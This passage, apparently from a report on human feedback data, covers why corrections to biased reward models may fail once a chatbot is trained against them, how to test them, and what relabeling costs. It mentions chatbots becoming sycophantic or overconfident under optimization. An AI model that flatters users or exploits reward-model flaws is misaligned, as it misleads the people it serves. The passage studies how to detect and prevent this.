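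The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. It constructs four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test results, and differ only in the starting chatbot. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and makes the chatbot worse in the fourth. None of the 30 published corrections it surveys came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

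A developer can check a corrected reward model by testing what a chatbot produces after being optimized against it. The developer can use the reward model to pick the best of many answers, or run a short round of training, with at least two different starting chatbots. The developer should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. This test can still miss biases it doesn't measure.

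### Paying again or paying differently

When a correction fails these tests, the developer can collect the doubtful labels again. It should choose which labels to redo by the conditions they were made under, because redoing only those the reward model disagrees with would fix errors in only one direction. Mixing in some pairs whose labels nobody doubts keeps the new annotators from guessing which ones are in question, and shows how much labels differ even when annotators are careful.

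Relabeling is affordable if the problem affects only a small part of the data. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 labels cost $125,000 at five minutes each and $250,000 at ten. Relabeling a tenth of the pairs at ten minutes each costs $25,000, which brings the total, including the test set, to about $153,000. Once nearly half of the labels are suspect, it would have been cheaper to spend ten minutes on every label from the start.

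Some changes to the pay rule cost even less. Paying for red-teaming conversations one at a time costs no more per conversation than paying by the set, although each person may do fewer, so the developer may have to recruit more people. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, also argue for improving how labels are collected, since developers can probably do only a limited amount once they have them. This is especially true when nearly all the annotators take the same shortcut, because the data then contain few careful labels to compare with the rest.
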